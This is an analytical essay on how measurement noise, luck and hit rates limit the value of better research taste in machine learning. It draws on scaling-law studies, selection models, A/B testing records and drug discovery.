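Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* that loss is regular throughout training, not just at the end. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on chess games and encoded images, giving each model the best amount of data for its size. They subtracted the estimated minimum loss from each loss curve, then rescaled the curve so that compute and remaining loss both ended at 1. The rescaled curves for all model sizes overlapped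 almost exactly.

When the learning rate declined towards zero, the rescaled curves for different model sizes differed less than the original curves for models of one size trained with different random seeds. This held for up to the last half of training. The rescaling divides each curve by its own final loss, which cancels luck that affected the whole run, so the close match doesn't let anyone predict a final loss more accurately than the noise allows. But it lets a researcher see small faults. In one test, a poor way of setting learning rates gave nearly the same final losses in small models as a good one, yet made the rescaled curves visibly differ between sizes.

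Small experiments often look noisier than they are. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that earlier researchers had found scaling laws unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie's team fitted a law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

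Most of that apparent noise therefore came from not knowing the right settings, and more searching could remove it. Larger models are less sensitive to their settings. The share of settings that came close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

Regular results at small scale don't guarantee a good forecast at large scale. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the estimated exponent matters more the further a researcher extrapolates. If the exponent on compute is wrong by 0.005, the predicted loss above the minimum will be off by about 1% at ten times the compute and 3.5% at a thousand times, errors that can be larger than the differences between good training methods.

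Loss also scales more predictably than the abilities people want from a model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, more often than not, performance on a particular task followed no predictable scaling law, even with the same training and test data. The paper cites a figure as low as 39% for the share of tasks that scale reliably. Better measurements might remove some of the irregularity.

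### Choosing what to measure

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of measurement matters. They used models trained on 25 collections of text and checked how often the collection that produced the better of two small models also produced the better of two large ones. Comparing small models is a common way to choose training data for large ones.

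The study defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over the last few saved versions from its training run, both relative to the average score. Measuring noise this way requires no extra runs, and across 20 one-billion-parameter models it correlated well with the variation between seeds. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often comparisons of small models identified the right winner (R² = 0.626). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well.

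Scoring the same models differently could greatly change this ratio. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, small models gave the same winner as large ones 51% of the time, no better than chance, when the score was the share of exactly correct answers. The figure was 90% when the score was the probability that the models assigned to the correct answers. Across all 30 benchmarks together, this change in scoring raised agreement from 77.0% to 83.7%, though it brought no improvement on a few, such as PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

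The new score helps only if it reflects what the researcher cares about. *Physics of Language Models* warns that loss alone is an unreliable guide to ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. If both are right, loss is a safer guide for choosing between network designs than between data sets.

Researchers can also reduce noise by comparing methods seed by seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether brief training on artificial symbols helps a 3-billion-parameter model. Across three seeds, the ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points, and the extra training added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7, so the gain varied less than the scores. On a grammar test, though, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so the extra training helped or hurt depending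 on the seed.

The noise floor therefore depends partly on how researchers design their experiments. They can lower it by using a better test or a paired comparison, and choosing these well is part of research taste. Noise in a badly measured experiment limits how well an outside forecaster can predict the results, but the person running the experiment could have reduced it.

### What nobody has measured well

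Average loss is regular and easy to measure. Benchmark scores are noisier, but a larger test or more repeats will usually fix that. Reinforcement learning results and newly acquired abilities can be so unstable that a single run is weak evidence.

Almost all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier. Jaffe and Sherburn could repeat their runs because each one was cheap. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares two ways of cleaning web text, measured variation between seeds only for its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, because of the cost, and describes this as common practice. At that size, the worst of five runs with one method beat the best of five with the other, so the comparison was clear. A laboratory that spends a large part of its computing power on one frontier model can't train it ten times to measure how much the result depends on chance.

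Larger models may be less noisy. They are easier to tune, and the 32-billion-parameter models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* varied less than the smaller ones. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models trained with different seeds become less alike early in training. The larger models later become more alike again, but the smallest never do.

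Other results suggest the opposite, that larger models can be less predictable. Both failed runs in *PolyPythias* were of the largest model. In a grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, nearly all three-layer networks scored around 70%. Six-layer networks mostly scored 100% but sometimes scored zero, because they could fully learn either the right rule or a wrong one. Even if a frontier model's loss is very predictable, whether it acquires some new ability might still depend on chance.

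## How much is better judgement worth when results are noisy?

A laboratory that can't repeat its largest runs has to rely on judgement to choose which ones to do. A simple model of selection, which breeders and personnel psychologists have used for decades, gives the value of that judgement. In this model, measurement noise and luck in the outcome have quite different effects.

### Picking the best of many ideas

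Suppose a team has n ideas and will adopt one of them. An idea's true value is the average improvement it would bring over many repeated runs, and these values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. A forecaster scores every idea in advance, and the scores have a correlation of ρ with the true values. The scores rank the ideas perfectly if ρ is 1 and are useless if ρ is 0.

The team picks the idea with the highest score. E(n) is the average value of the largest of n numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, E(n) is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws it is about 3.24. It never exceeds √(2 ln n). It grows slowly, so going from 100 ideas to 1,000 raises the expected top score by less than three quarters of a standard deviation.

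The top idea's score is therefore E(n) standard deviations above the average score. Its true value will usually be less exceptional, because a very high score tends to be partly a mistake. If scores and values follow a joint bell curve, an idea whose score is z standard deviations above average has a true value that averages only ρz standard deviations above average. Putting the two steps together, the chosen idea beats the average idea by

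gain = ρ × σ × E(n).

A perfect forecaster has ρ = 1 and gains σE(n). Any other forecaster gains a fraction ρ of that, which equals √R² because R² is the square of the correlation.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² of 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 on small machine learning problems, which makes ρ 0.7. If the team has 100 ideas whose true values have a standard deviation of one benchmark point, a forecaster with that ρ will pick one that is on average 1.76 points above the mean. A perfect forecaster would pick one 2.51 points above it. The first forecaster gets 70% of the possible gain, so better forecasting could multiply the gain from one pick by at most 1/0.7, or 1.43.

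The gain from forecasting is proportional to the square root of R², which supports the ceiling argument. A forecaster with an R² of only 0.25 gets half the gain that perfect foresight would give, so even unlimited improvement could only double that forecaster's gain.

But the limit of 1.43 applies to the gain over the average idea, which may itself do harm. If the average idea lowers the score by one point, the forecaster with ρ = 0.7 achieves a net improvement of 0.76 points and the perfect forecaster achieves 1.51, twice as much. With only 10 ideas to choose from, the first would gain 0.08 points (1.08 − 1) and the second 0.54, nearly seven times as much. When most ideas fail, a modest difference in correlation can determine whether a research programme makes any progress.

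### When a forecast beats an experiment

A team could also ignore the forecaster, run every idea once, and adopt the one with the highest result. Each result is the idea's true value plus measurement noise, which has a standard deviation of τ. Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between ideas:

r = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

The noise is independent of the true values, so the covariance between results and true values is σ². Dividing by the two standard deviations, σ and √(σ² + τ²), gives a correlation of √r. The result of a single run can therefore be compared directly with a forecast, whose correlation with the true value is ρ. If ρ is greater than √r, a team will do better by relying on the forecast without running anything than by running every idea once and relying on the results.

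At real noise levels, a team can be on either side of this line, depending on the benchmark. Madaan and colleagues measured a standard deviation between seeds of 0.21 points on HellaSwag and 0.80 on ARC-Challenge. Suppose a team has ten ideas whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on either test. One run is quite reliable on HellaSwag (r = 0.85) but not on ARC-Challenge (r = 0.28). The table gives the average gain, in points, over picking an idea at random.

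| How the team picks | Runs needed | Gain on HellaSwag | Gain on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest result from one run of each idea | 10 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Highest forecast, ρ = 0.7 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Forecast with ρ = 0.7 combined with one run of each idea | 10 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Highest forecast, ρ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Perfect knowledge | – | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On the quiet test, ten runs easily beat the forecast, and a team that has already done them gains almost nothing by also consulting the forecaster. Taste is still useful there because it can let the team do fewer runs. On the noisy test, the forecast is better than ten runs and uses no compute.

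Repeating each run raises its reliability, because averaging k runs divides the noise variance by k. Breeders do the same with crops. Iowa State University's *Selection Response* explains that adding replicates reduces the part of the measured variation that comes from error, which raises the estimated heritability, the breeding counterpart of reliability. The number of runs of every idea that would match a forecaster is

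k = (τ²/σ²) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

On ARC-Challenge, a forecaster with ρ = 0.7 is as useful as running every idea about 2.5 times, and one with ρ = 0.9 is as useful as running every idea about 11 times. On HellaSwag, where results are less noisy, the same improvement from 0.7 to 0.9 is worth little more than half a run per idea. Measurement noise can therefore make better taste more valuable, because it makes experiments less informative.

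This wouldn't help much if noise also stopped people from acquiring taste. Researchers and AI systems learn which ideas work from the same noisy results, so a team with few past experiments might never reach a ρ of 0.7. The problem shrinks as results accumulate, because noise in separate experiments tends to cancel out when someone looks for patterns across hundreds of them.

Noise also makes the apparent winner look better than it is. In the ARC-Challenge example, the idea with the highest of the ten results will seem about 1.45 points better than average, but its true advantage will average 0.41. A researcher who builds the next experiment on that result may be relying on an improvement that is mostly luck. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a single agent doing both the research and the coding was slightly more likely than the usual pair of agents to pursue gains that were only noise in the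 validation score.

### Luck in the outcome itself

So far, each idea has had a fixed true value, and noise has only obscured it. But a laboratory that trains a frontier model only once is left with that model, including any abilities it gained or missed by chance because of its random seed.

Let c be the share of the variation in value that anyone could foresee. No forecaster's correlation with the value, ρ, can exceed √c. If half the variation is luck, the limit is about 0.71, so a forecaster with ρ = 0.7 has nearly reached it. A successor, however much more intelligent, could increase the gain by only about 1%. Luck therefore limits the payoff from better taste as well as the accuracy of predictions.

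Variation between seeds can be measurement noise or luck that affects actual value, depending on what the team keeps. If the team is choosing a recipe to reuse in a later run, a lucky seed is noise, because the luck won't carry over. If the team will release the trained model itself, it keeps the benefit of the lucky seed, provided the model is really better and doesn't just happen to suit a particular set of test questions.

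Experiments are also more useful in the second case. A team with enough compute to train all ten models and keep the best one benefits from luck as well as good ideas, and gets the full σE(n). No forecaster could do that without running anything. So when outcomes are largely luck and runs take little compute, training every candidate should work better than relying on taste. When runs take too much compute to repeat, neither approach can do much about luck, except by finding changes that make success more likely with any seed.

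### Correcting a measured R²

An R² such as 0.49 usually comes from comparing predictions with measured results, not with true values. The correlation between predictions and results is ρ√r, so

measured R² = r × true R².

If the results have reliability r, the highest R² anyone could expect to measure is r. Dividing the measured R² by r gives the true R². If r is 0.8, a measured R² of 0.49 corresponds to a true R² of about 0.61. The forecaster would then be getting 78% of the possible gain, so perfect foresight could multiply the gain by at most 1.28, instead of the 1.43 implied by the measured R².

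The correction grows quickly as reliability falls. With r = 0.6, the true R² would be 0.82 and the remaining improvement at most 11%. With r = 0.5, the true R² would be 0.98, so a forecaster that seemed to explain half the variation would be nearly perfect. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, and they say they don't know how well a perfect predictor could have done. Their forecaster, with an observed R² of 0.49, could therefore have a lot of room to improve or hardly any.

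If the unreliable part of the results was luck in the value, the remaining improvement is the same. With c = 0.8, the best possible correlation is √0.8, or about 0.89, and dividing that by 0.7 again gives 1.28. A record of single runs therefore limits how much better any forecaster could do at picking from that pool, whichever kind of randomness caused the scatter, but measuring that limit requires repeated runs. The two kinds of randomness also call for different responses, because averaging can remove measurement noise but not the luck in a model that a team will train only once.

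### Which runs to skip and which to repeat

A team can use predictions to choose the best idea outright, and also to decide which experiments are worth their compute. The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the team learns something before making it. An experiment that couldn't change the decision has no such value, even if its result is very accurate.

Suppose a forecaster puts idea A ahead of idea B by d points, and the uncertainty about the true difference has a standard deviation of s. Without an experiment, the team would adopt A. An experiment pays only if it shows that B is better. If it could reveal the true difference exactly, its average benefit would be

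s × [φ(x) − x(1 − Φ(x))], where x = d/s,

φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and 1 − Φ(x) is the area to the right of x. When the two ideas look equally good, the benefit is 0.40s. When A leads by one standard deviation, it falls to 0.083s, and at two standard deviations to 0.0085s. Testing the close call is worth 47 times as much as testing the one where A has a clear lead.

The same reasoning can help a team choose how many times to run each idea. Suppose two ideas look equally good, with s = 0.5 points, and the test has a seed noise of 0.8 points. One run of each idea is worth about 0.08 points on average. Four runs of each are worth 0.13, sixteen of each 0.17, and unlimited runs 0.20. Going from four to sixteen takes 24 more runs and adds only 0.04 points, so the team should probably use those runs to test other ideas. If one idea had been forecast to beat the other by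 1 point, even unlimited runs would have been worth only 0.004.

A prediction also helps a researcher interpret a result. Suppose she expects an idea to have no effect, give or take 0.5 points, and a single run shows a gain of 1.5. On ARC-Challenge, the sensible estimate of the true gain is about 0.4 points, and she should repeat the run before building on it. On HellaSwag, the estimate is nearly 1.3, and a repeat would probably add little. A researcher with no prior expectation can't make this adjustment, so she has to either repeat every run or accept every result.

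Jaffe and Sherburn make the same case for predicting experiments. A researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, and can use the compute for experiments whose outcomes are uncertain. In one version of their test, they required Claude Opus 5.0 to write at least 200,000 tokens while an experiment ran, unless the experiment finished first, so that it wouldn't wait idly. It often recorded numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. In the ordinary set-up, Claude Fable 5.1 put several training runs into each experiment and rarely abandoned one midway, except because of a bug. Human participants typically changed one thing at a time.

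These decisions depend on how well a forecaster can judge the uncertainty of each of its predictions, because the value of a run depends on d/s and not on d alone. R² doesn't measure this ability. Two forecasters with the same R² could save very different amounts of compute if only one could tell which of its predictions to doubt. Even a forecaster whose ranking of ideas is already close to the limit may be able to get better at judging its own uncertainty.

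### Quality and quantity in drug discovery

The drug industry has faced a similar choice between testing more candidates and judging them better. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Over part of that period, combinatorial chemistry increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

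Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, tried to explain the contrast with a model much like the one above. Each candidate has a score from a screening test and a true usefulness in patients, and the correlation between the two is the test's predictive validity. The company develops the candidates that score above a threshold, which it can set higher if it screens more candidates. The model gives the share of developed candidates that turn out to be good.

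When good candidates are rare, that share is extremely sensitive to the correlation. Over much of the range Scannell and Bosley studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 did more than screening ten times as many candidates, and they say it can offset 100-fold changes in screening efficiency. Most people in the field would consider a difference of 0.1 small or impossible to detect. When the correlation was very low, screening thousands of times as many candidates barely helped.

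A modest improvement in judgement can help more than screening ten times as many candidates. Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, and a company develops only the best-scoring one in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, about 35% of the candidates it develops will be good. If it develops only the best one in 100,000 instead, the figure rises to about 46%. If it keeps the original number and improves the correlation to 0.6, the figure rises to about 52%.

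Scannell and Bosley also compared one good test with a series of weaker ones. In their example, a tenth of the candidates were good, and each test passed the top-scoring tenth of those it screened. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 required screening 14 candidates for each good one found. Two tests in series, each with a correlation of 0.7, required 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 required 70. The single test also passed a smaller proportion of bad candidates. A machine learning team that tries ideas on a small model, then a medium one, then a large one is also running tests in series, and it loses good ideas at every stage where results on the smaller model poorly predict results on the larger one.

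Scannell, Bosley and colleagues report in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that researchers who tested a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 were more productive at finding antibacterial drugs than companies that screened about ten million compounds against isolated targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They estimate that raising the correlation of the whole preclinical process from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug candidate that enters human trials. The usual methods of valuing drug projects would miss this because, according to *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (2025), they ignore how good the decisions are at each step.

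The broader historical explanation is much less certain. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that the best screening tests produced successful drugs and so made further research on those diseases unprofitable, which left the industry with worse tests for harder diseases. Nobody has measured the decline in correlation directly, which would be difficult because the candidates that a test rejects almost never reach patients. A machine learning laboratory, by contrast, can run a random sample of the ideas its forecaster rejected and find out how many were good.

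The ratio of ten or 100 to one also doesn't hold for every pool. If a machine learning team picks the best-scoring of 100 ideas with a correlation of 0.5, its choice will truly be in the top 1% about 13% of the time. Improving the correlation to 0.6 raises this to 19%, while considering 1,000 ideas instead raises it to 23%. The larger pool also helps more under the selection formula, increasing the gain by 29%, compared with 20% for the better correlation. Adding ideas to a small pool is still worthwhile. But the formula multiplies ρ by E(n), so an AI system that can easily generate thousands of ideas benefits more from a given improvement in taste than a person with ten ideas does.

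### Where the model errs

The model assumes that the true values of ideas follow a bell curve. It understates the value of better taste if a few ideas are vastly better than the rest and better taste can identify them. If the forecaster's correlation comes from spotting terrible ideas and it can't tell the good ones apart, the model overstates the value of taste, because the team only adopts ideas from the top of the list. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and got results that were sometimes identical, often similar, and sometimes different in predictable ways.

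A second assumption is that everyone chooses from the same pool of ideas, but good researchers also have better ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked three AI models for changes that would improve a score. Claude Fable 5.1's suggestions did so 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%. In the example with 100 ideas, replacing a forecaster at ρ = 0.7 with a perfect one adds 0.75 standard deviations to the quality of the chosen idea. Raising the average quality of the ideas by the same amount would help just as much, and the formula doesn't limit how far that average could rise. The 1.43-fold limit therefore understates how much better taste could help, because it covers choosing between ideas but not coming up with them.

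A forecaster's R² also depends on the pool of ideas it is judging. If a forecaster with an R² of 0.49 discards the half of the pool it rates lowest, its R² on the remaining ideas will be only about 0.26, because they differ less in ways it can detect. A team that applies a published R² to a shortlist it has already screened will overestimate how well its forecaster can choose from that shortlist, and so underestimate how much a better forecaster could add.

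Finally, in the model, the team picks one idea and tests none. Real teams usually try several ideas and keep the best. Suppose the forecaster with ρ = 0.7 chooses ten ideas out of 100, and the team tests all ten accurately. The best of them will have roughly 95% of the value of the best idea in the pool, compared with 70% for a single untested pick and 61% for the best of ten ideas chosen at random. Perfect foresight would then add only about 5% to the value of the team's final idea. When ideas are easy to test accurately, the one-pick model therefore greatly overstates how much the outcome could still improve with better taste.

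However, a perfect forecaster would have needed at most one run to reach the same point, instead of ten. The remaining advantage is the compute saved, which a team can use for further rounds of research, learning from each round before choosing the next.

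## Does a limit on the hit rate limit the payoff?

A perfect forecaster would never run an experiment that fails, but would still get at most one success per experiment. If the best human researchers succeed in a share p of their experiments, perfect foresight could therefore multiply their successes per experiment by at most 1/p. That limit is a factor of five if their hit rate is 20%, and a factor of two if it is 50%.

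This limit would hold even if every experiment were perfectly predictable, unlike the limits from noise and chaos. It depends only on how often researchers succeed now.

### How often experiments succeed

Published improvements to the transformer often fail when somebody else tries them. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) reimplemented more than 40 of them, using a baseline model with 223 million parameters, and found that most gave no meaningful gain. The ones that helped were mostly minor changes, changes that made the model bigger or slower, or changes first developed in the code base used for the tests. Programming errors probably don't explain the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. But the team deliberately kept the training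 settings fixed, which may have hurt ideas that needed different ones.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion parameters, again without tuning each one. On the average of 12 benchmarks, six changes beat the unchanged model by more than twice the seed noise, six did worse by more than that margin, and seven fell within it. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, only two of the gains were still significant. One of those two methods then failed to train with 3 billion parameters on all three seeds. The hit rate was therefore 32%, 11% or 5%, depending on what counts as a success, and the corresponding bound was about 3, 10 or 19. The bound rises because a stricter definition of success lowers the measured hit rate of today's researchers, which leaves more room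 for improvement.

Some ideas work but help less than their inventors reported. Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimizers, the rules that decide how training adjusts a model's parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. After Ma carefully tuned all ten, the best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. An advantage can also disappear. The inventors of the optimizer LAMB reported that it beat the older Adam when each training step used a very large batch of text, but *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) then got a lower loss with Adam (1.277) than LAMB had reached (1.342).

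These studies measure how often published ideas still work, not how often a good researcher's experiments succeed. A published idea has usually worked at least once for its inventors, so the hit rate for untested ideas is probably lower. But a laboratory that tuned each idea separately would get some of the failed ideas to work.

Internet companies keep better records. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with a group that sees the old version. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects several companies' estimates of how many of their tested ideas were real improvements. The last column gives the resulting bound.

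| Company | Success rate (p) | Most that perfect foresight could multiply successes per test (1/p) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 3 |
| Bing | 15% | 6.7 |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 10 |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 12.5 |

The companies may count successes differently, but their success rates are all low, even though teams had thought all these ideas worth building. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported in a talk on Microsoft's experiments that a third of the ideas helped, a third made no detectable difference and a third did damage.

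Some of the recorded successes are also false. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that when 10% of ideas work, 22% of statistically significant gains come from ideas with no real effect, even if the tests are large enough to detect 80% of the good ideas. In 100 such tests, about ten ideas would seem to work, but two of those would have no real effect, and the tests would miss two good ideas.

The bound assumes there are enough good ideas to fill every run. According to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026), Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments in a year and a half and raised conversion, the share of visitors who book, by a total of 6%. The average successful experiment added 0.3%, so about 20 must have succeeded, which matches the 8% in the table. If those 20 were the team's only good ideas, it could have gained the same 6% with perfect foresight by running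 20 experiments instead of 250. The team would have needed 250 good ideas to get 12.5 times as many successes.

### When a few successes matter most

Counting successes treats them all as equally valuable. That is reasonable if their values follow something like a bell curve, where very large values almost never occur. In a fat-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but still account for much of the total.

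A tail coefficient, α, measures how quickly large values become rare. In the standard case, the chance of a gain larger than s is proportional to s^−α. Multiplying s by ten makes such gains 10,000 times as rare if α is 4, but only about 14 times as rare if α is 1.15.

In *A/B Testing* (2018), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. α was 1.15 for session success, which measures whether people find what they are searching for. One experiment appeared to improve this measure by 1.5%, about 24 times the standard deviation across experiments. For the three other short-run measures, α was between 0.8 and 1.3. In a later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), the same team notes that experiments at Facebook and eBay also have fat tails.

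A newsletter article, *The inequality of A/B testing*, quotes a later version of the Bing study in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains. Suppose 15 of every 100 ideas succeed and the best two produce 74.8% of the gains. Those two are then worth, on average, about 19 times as much as each of the other 13 successes. A researcher who tested only ideas as good as the best two would gain about 37 times as much per test as one who tested all 100, but would succeed only 6.7 times as often.

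However, the researcher would have to recognise the best ideas in advance, and Azevedo and colleagues describe these large successes as unpredictable. They conclude from fat tails that companies should test more ideas and rely less on judging them beforehand.

In their model, a company divides a fixed number of users between tests, then adopts every idea that looks worthwhile. Tests with more users are less noisy. When tails are thin (α > 3), a tiny test is nearly worthless because it will rarely change the company's decision, so the company does better with a few large tests. When tails are fat enough (α < 3), even a small test will reveal the huge successes that account for most of the value. Adding users to that test only helps to detect smaller effects, so the company does better to use them to test another idea.

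Bing's average test used about 20 million users, and the model suggests that tests with 1 to 5 million would capture a large fraction of the value. Running 20% more tests, each with correspondingly fewer users, would raise expected profits by 18.49%. Bing could find the extra ideas just by no longer screening proposals before testing them. But the calculation assumes that the extra ideas are as good as those Bing already tests. If the screening works at all, the rejected ideas are worse, and the gain would be smaller.

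Which strategy is best also depends on what the company measures. For two long-run measures of how much people use Bing, α was about 4, so under the model, the best strategy is to run a few large tests of the same kinds of ideas.

A test with hundreds of visits can still be too small to rely on. Kohavi and colleagues re-examined a published test of 919 visits in which replacing square buttons with rounded ones seemed to raise clicks by 55%. Three repeats with about 2 to 3 million users each showed gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. A team that runs small tests has to require much stronger results before it adopts a change.

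It's unclear whether improvements in machine learning have fat tails. In the test of 19 transformer changes, the best gain was 0.9 percentage points and the next best was 0.7, so no gain stood out, while the worst change lowered performance by 16 points. But if only 2% of ideas were exceptional, a sample of 19 would include none 68% of the time.

The advice to run many small tests also fits machine learning less well than it fits a website. A website test with fewer users is noisier but still right on average, whereas an experiment on a small model can mislead however often it is repeated, because an idea may work at that size but not at a larger one. Zhao, Lu and colleagues found that the ranking of promising methods changed between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters (rank correlation −0.27). The top method at the larger size had shown no clear gain at the smaller one. Someone who understood why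 the ranking changed would have an advantage that running more small tests couldn't replace.

### Better ideas

The bound of 1/p compares two ways of choosing from the same ideas, but a researcher with better taste may also design different experiments. The team with 100 ideas had a hit rate of only 50% even when it chose perfectly. A researcher who proposed ten new ideas, nine of which worked, would have a hit rate of 90% even if they couldn't predict which one would fail.

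Better ideas still can't push the hit rate above 100%. Once it is high, further improvement has to come from larger gains per success.

Teams may have better ideas after learning from failed experiments. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on research and experimentation, divides research output into the number of experiments, the insight gained from each one, and the choice of what to explore. A hit rate doesn't measure the insight gained. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reports that about 12% of the company's experiments produce a winner, but about 64% give a valid result that helps with a product decision. The 64% includes experiments showing that a change did harm or clearly made no difference. Spotify's *What experiments teach you* describes a team that began proposing noticeably different kinds of changes after hundreds of results had corrected its sense of what matters. This is one anecdote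 from a company that sells experimentation software, but it shows how a failed experiment can make later ones more valuable.

The most valuable ideas may succeed less often. Suppose 60% of one team's safe ideas succeed and add 1 unit of progress each, while 5% of another team's ambitious ideas succeed and add 40 each. On average, the first team gains 0.6 units per test and the second gains 2. Azevedo and colleagues similarly suggest that Bing would benefit from ideas that were worse on average but had a better chance of a very large success. So a laboratory's hit rate could fall as its taste improved, and a laboratory that rewarded researchers for a high hit rate could make less progress with the same compute.

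### Chains of choices

Some projects succeed only if the researcher gets several choices right. Suppose a new training method depends on four successive choices, such as the data, objective, network and training schedule, and a researcher has a 20% chance of getting each one right.

If the researcher can't tell whether the four choices were right until the end, a whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so success takes about 625 whole attempts on average. If a run after each choice shows whether it was right, each choice takes five runs on average and the whole project takes 20. With perfect foresight, the project takes 4 runs, one for each choice.

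Foresight therefore reduces the average number of runs by a factor of 5 when feedback comes after every step and by a factor of 625 when it comes only at the end. The 1/p bound still holds for whole attempts, but p is now 0.0016. The table gives the average number of runs for several levels of taste, assuming each choice takes one run and a whole attempt takes four.

| Chance of getting each choice right | Runs needed, feedback only at the end | Runs needed, feedback after each choice |
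|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,500 | 20 |
| 30% | 494 | 13 |
| 40% | 156 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 |

In a project with four choices, a researcher whose chance of getting each one right rises from 20% to 40% needs half as many runs if feedback comes after each choice, but a sixteenth as many if it comes only at the end. In general, if p is the chance of getting each choice right, k choices take an average of k/p runs with feedback after each one and k/p^k with feedback only at the end. Small improvements in taste therefore matter most in long projects with late feedback, where people also get the fewest chances to learn taste from experience.

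These figures assume that the researcher learns nothing from failed attempts. If each choice had exactly five options and the researcher never repeated a failure, they would need an average of about 313 whole attempts without feedback, or 12 runs with it. The example also assumes that one wrong choice makes the whole attempt fail. But many improvements add up, as Airbnb's did. These don't form a chain, so the ordinary bound of 1/p is more accurate for them.

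A researcher can also avoid the problem by designing a way to check each step, which is part of research taste. Checking each step cuts the average number of runs from 2,500 to 20, even if the researcher's choices are no better. Perfect foresight would then reduce it by only another factor of 5.

But the check has to be reliable. Loss is the usual early signal in language model training, and it is badly misleading for some changes. Zhao, Lu and colleagues tried a simpler replacement for the standard attention formula, which decides how much weight each word gives to the others. Loss rose by only 2.4%, but the average benchmark score fell by 16 points. A team that checked only the loss would have thought the change nearly harmless and built on it.

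Machine learning has both kinds of project. Testing a change to a small model gives a useful result within hours. A choice made early in training a frontier model may not show its full effect until months later, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By then, it is hard to tell which of many choices was responsible for the result.

### Genetic evidence in drug development

Few fields get feedback as late as drug development. A candidate has to pass three phases of human trials before approval. Only about 10% of programmes that start trials succeed, so the bound of 1/p is about 10.

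Understanding the causes of a disease seems to provide part of that. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease with 81,939 known links between genes and human traits. A pair had genetic support if researchers had linked the gene for the drug's target to the same disease or a very similar trait. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from phase 1 trials to the market.

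With a base rate of 10%, that means about three in four of the supported programmes would still fail. For Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause, the ratio was 3.7, and about two in three would still fail.

The advantage was greatest in the second and third phases, which test whether a drug works, and smallest in the first. Because a drug has to pass all the phases, modest improvements multiply. A 38% increase in the success rate at each of three stages would produce the overall ratio of 2.6.

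Evidence about causes predicted success better when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene, but its predictive value didn't depend on how strongly the gene affected the disease. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* found a similar pattern. Approval was 2.84 times as likely for targets whose genes had variants that probably cause disease by altering the protein, and 1.57 times as likely for targets with only weaker molecular evidence.

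There is also no sign yet that the useful discoveries are running out. Minikel and colleagues found no significant decline in the ratio for more recently discovered links, even though one might expect the most informative links to be found first.

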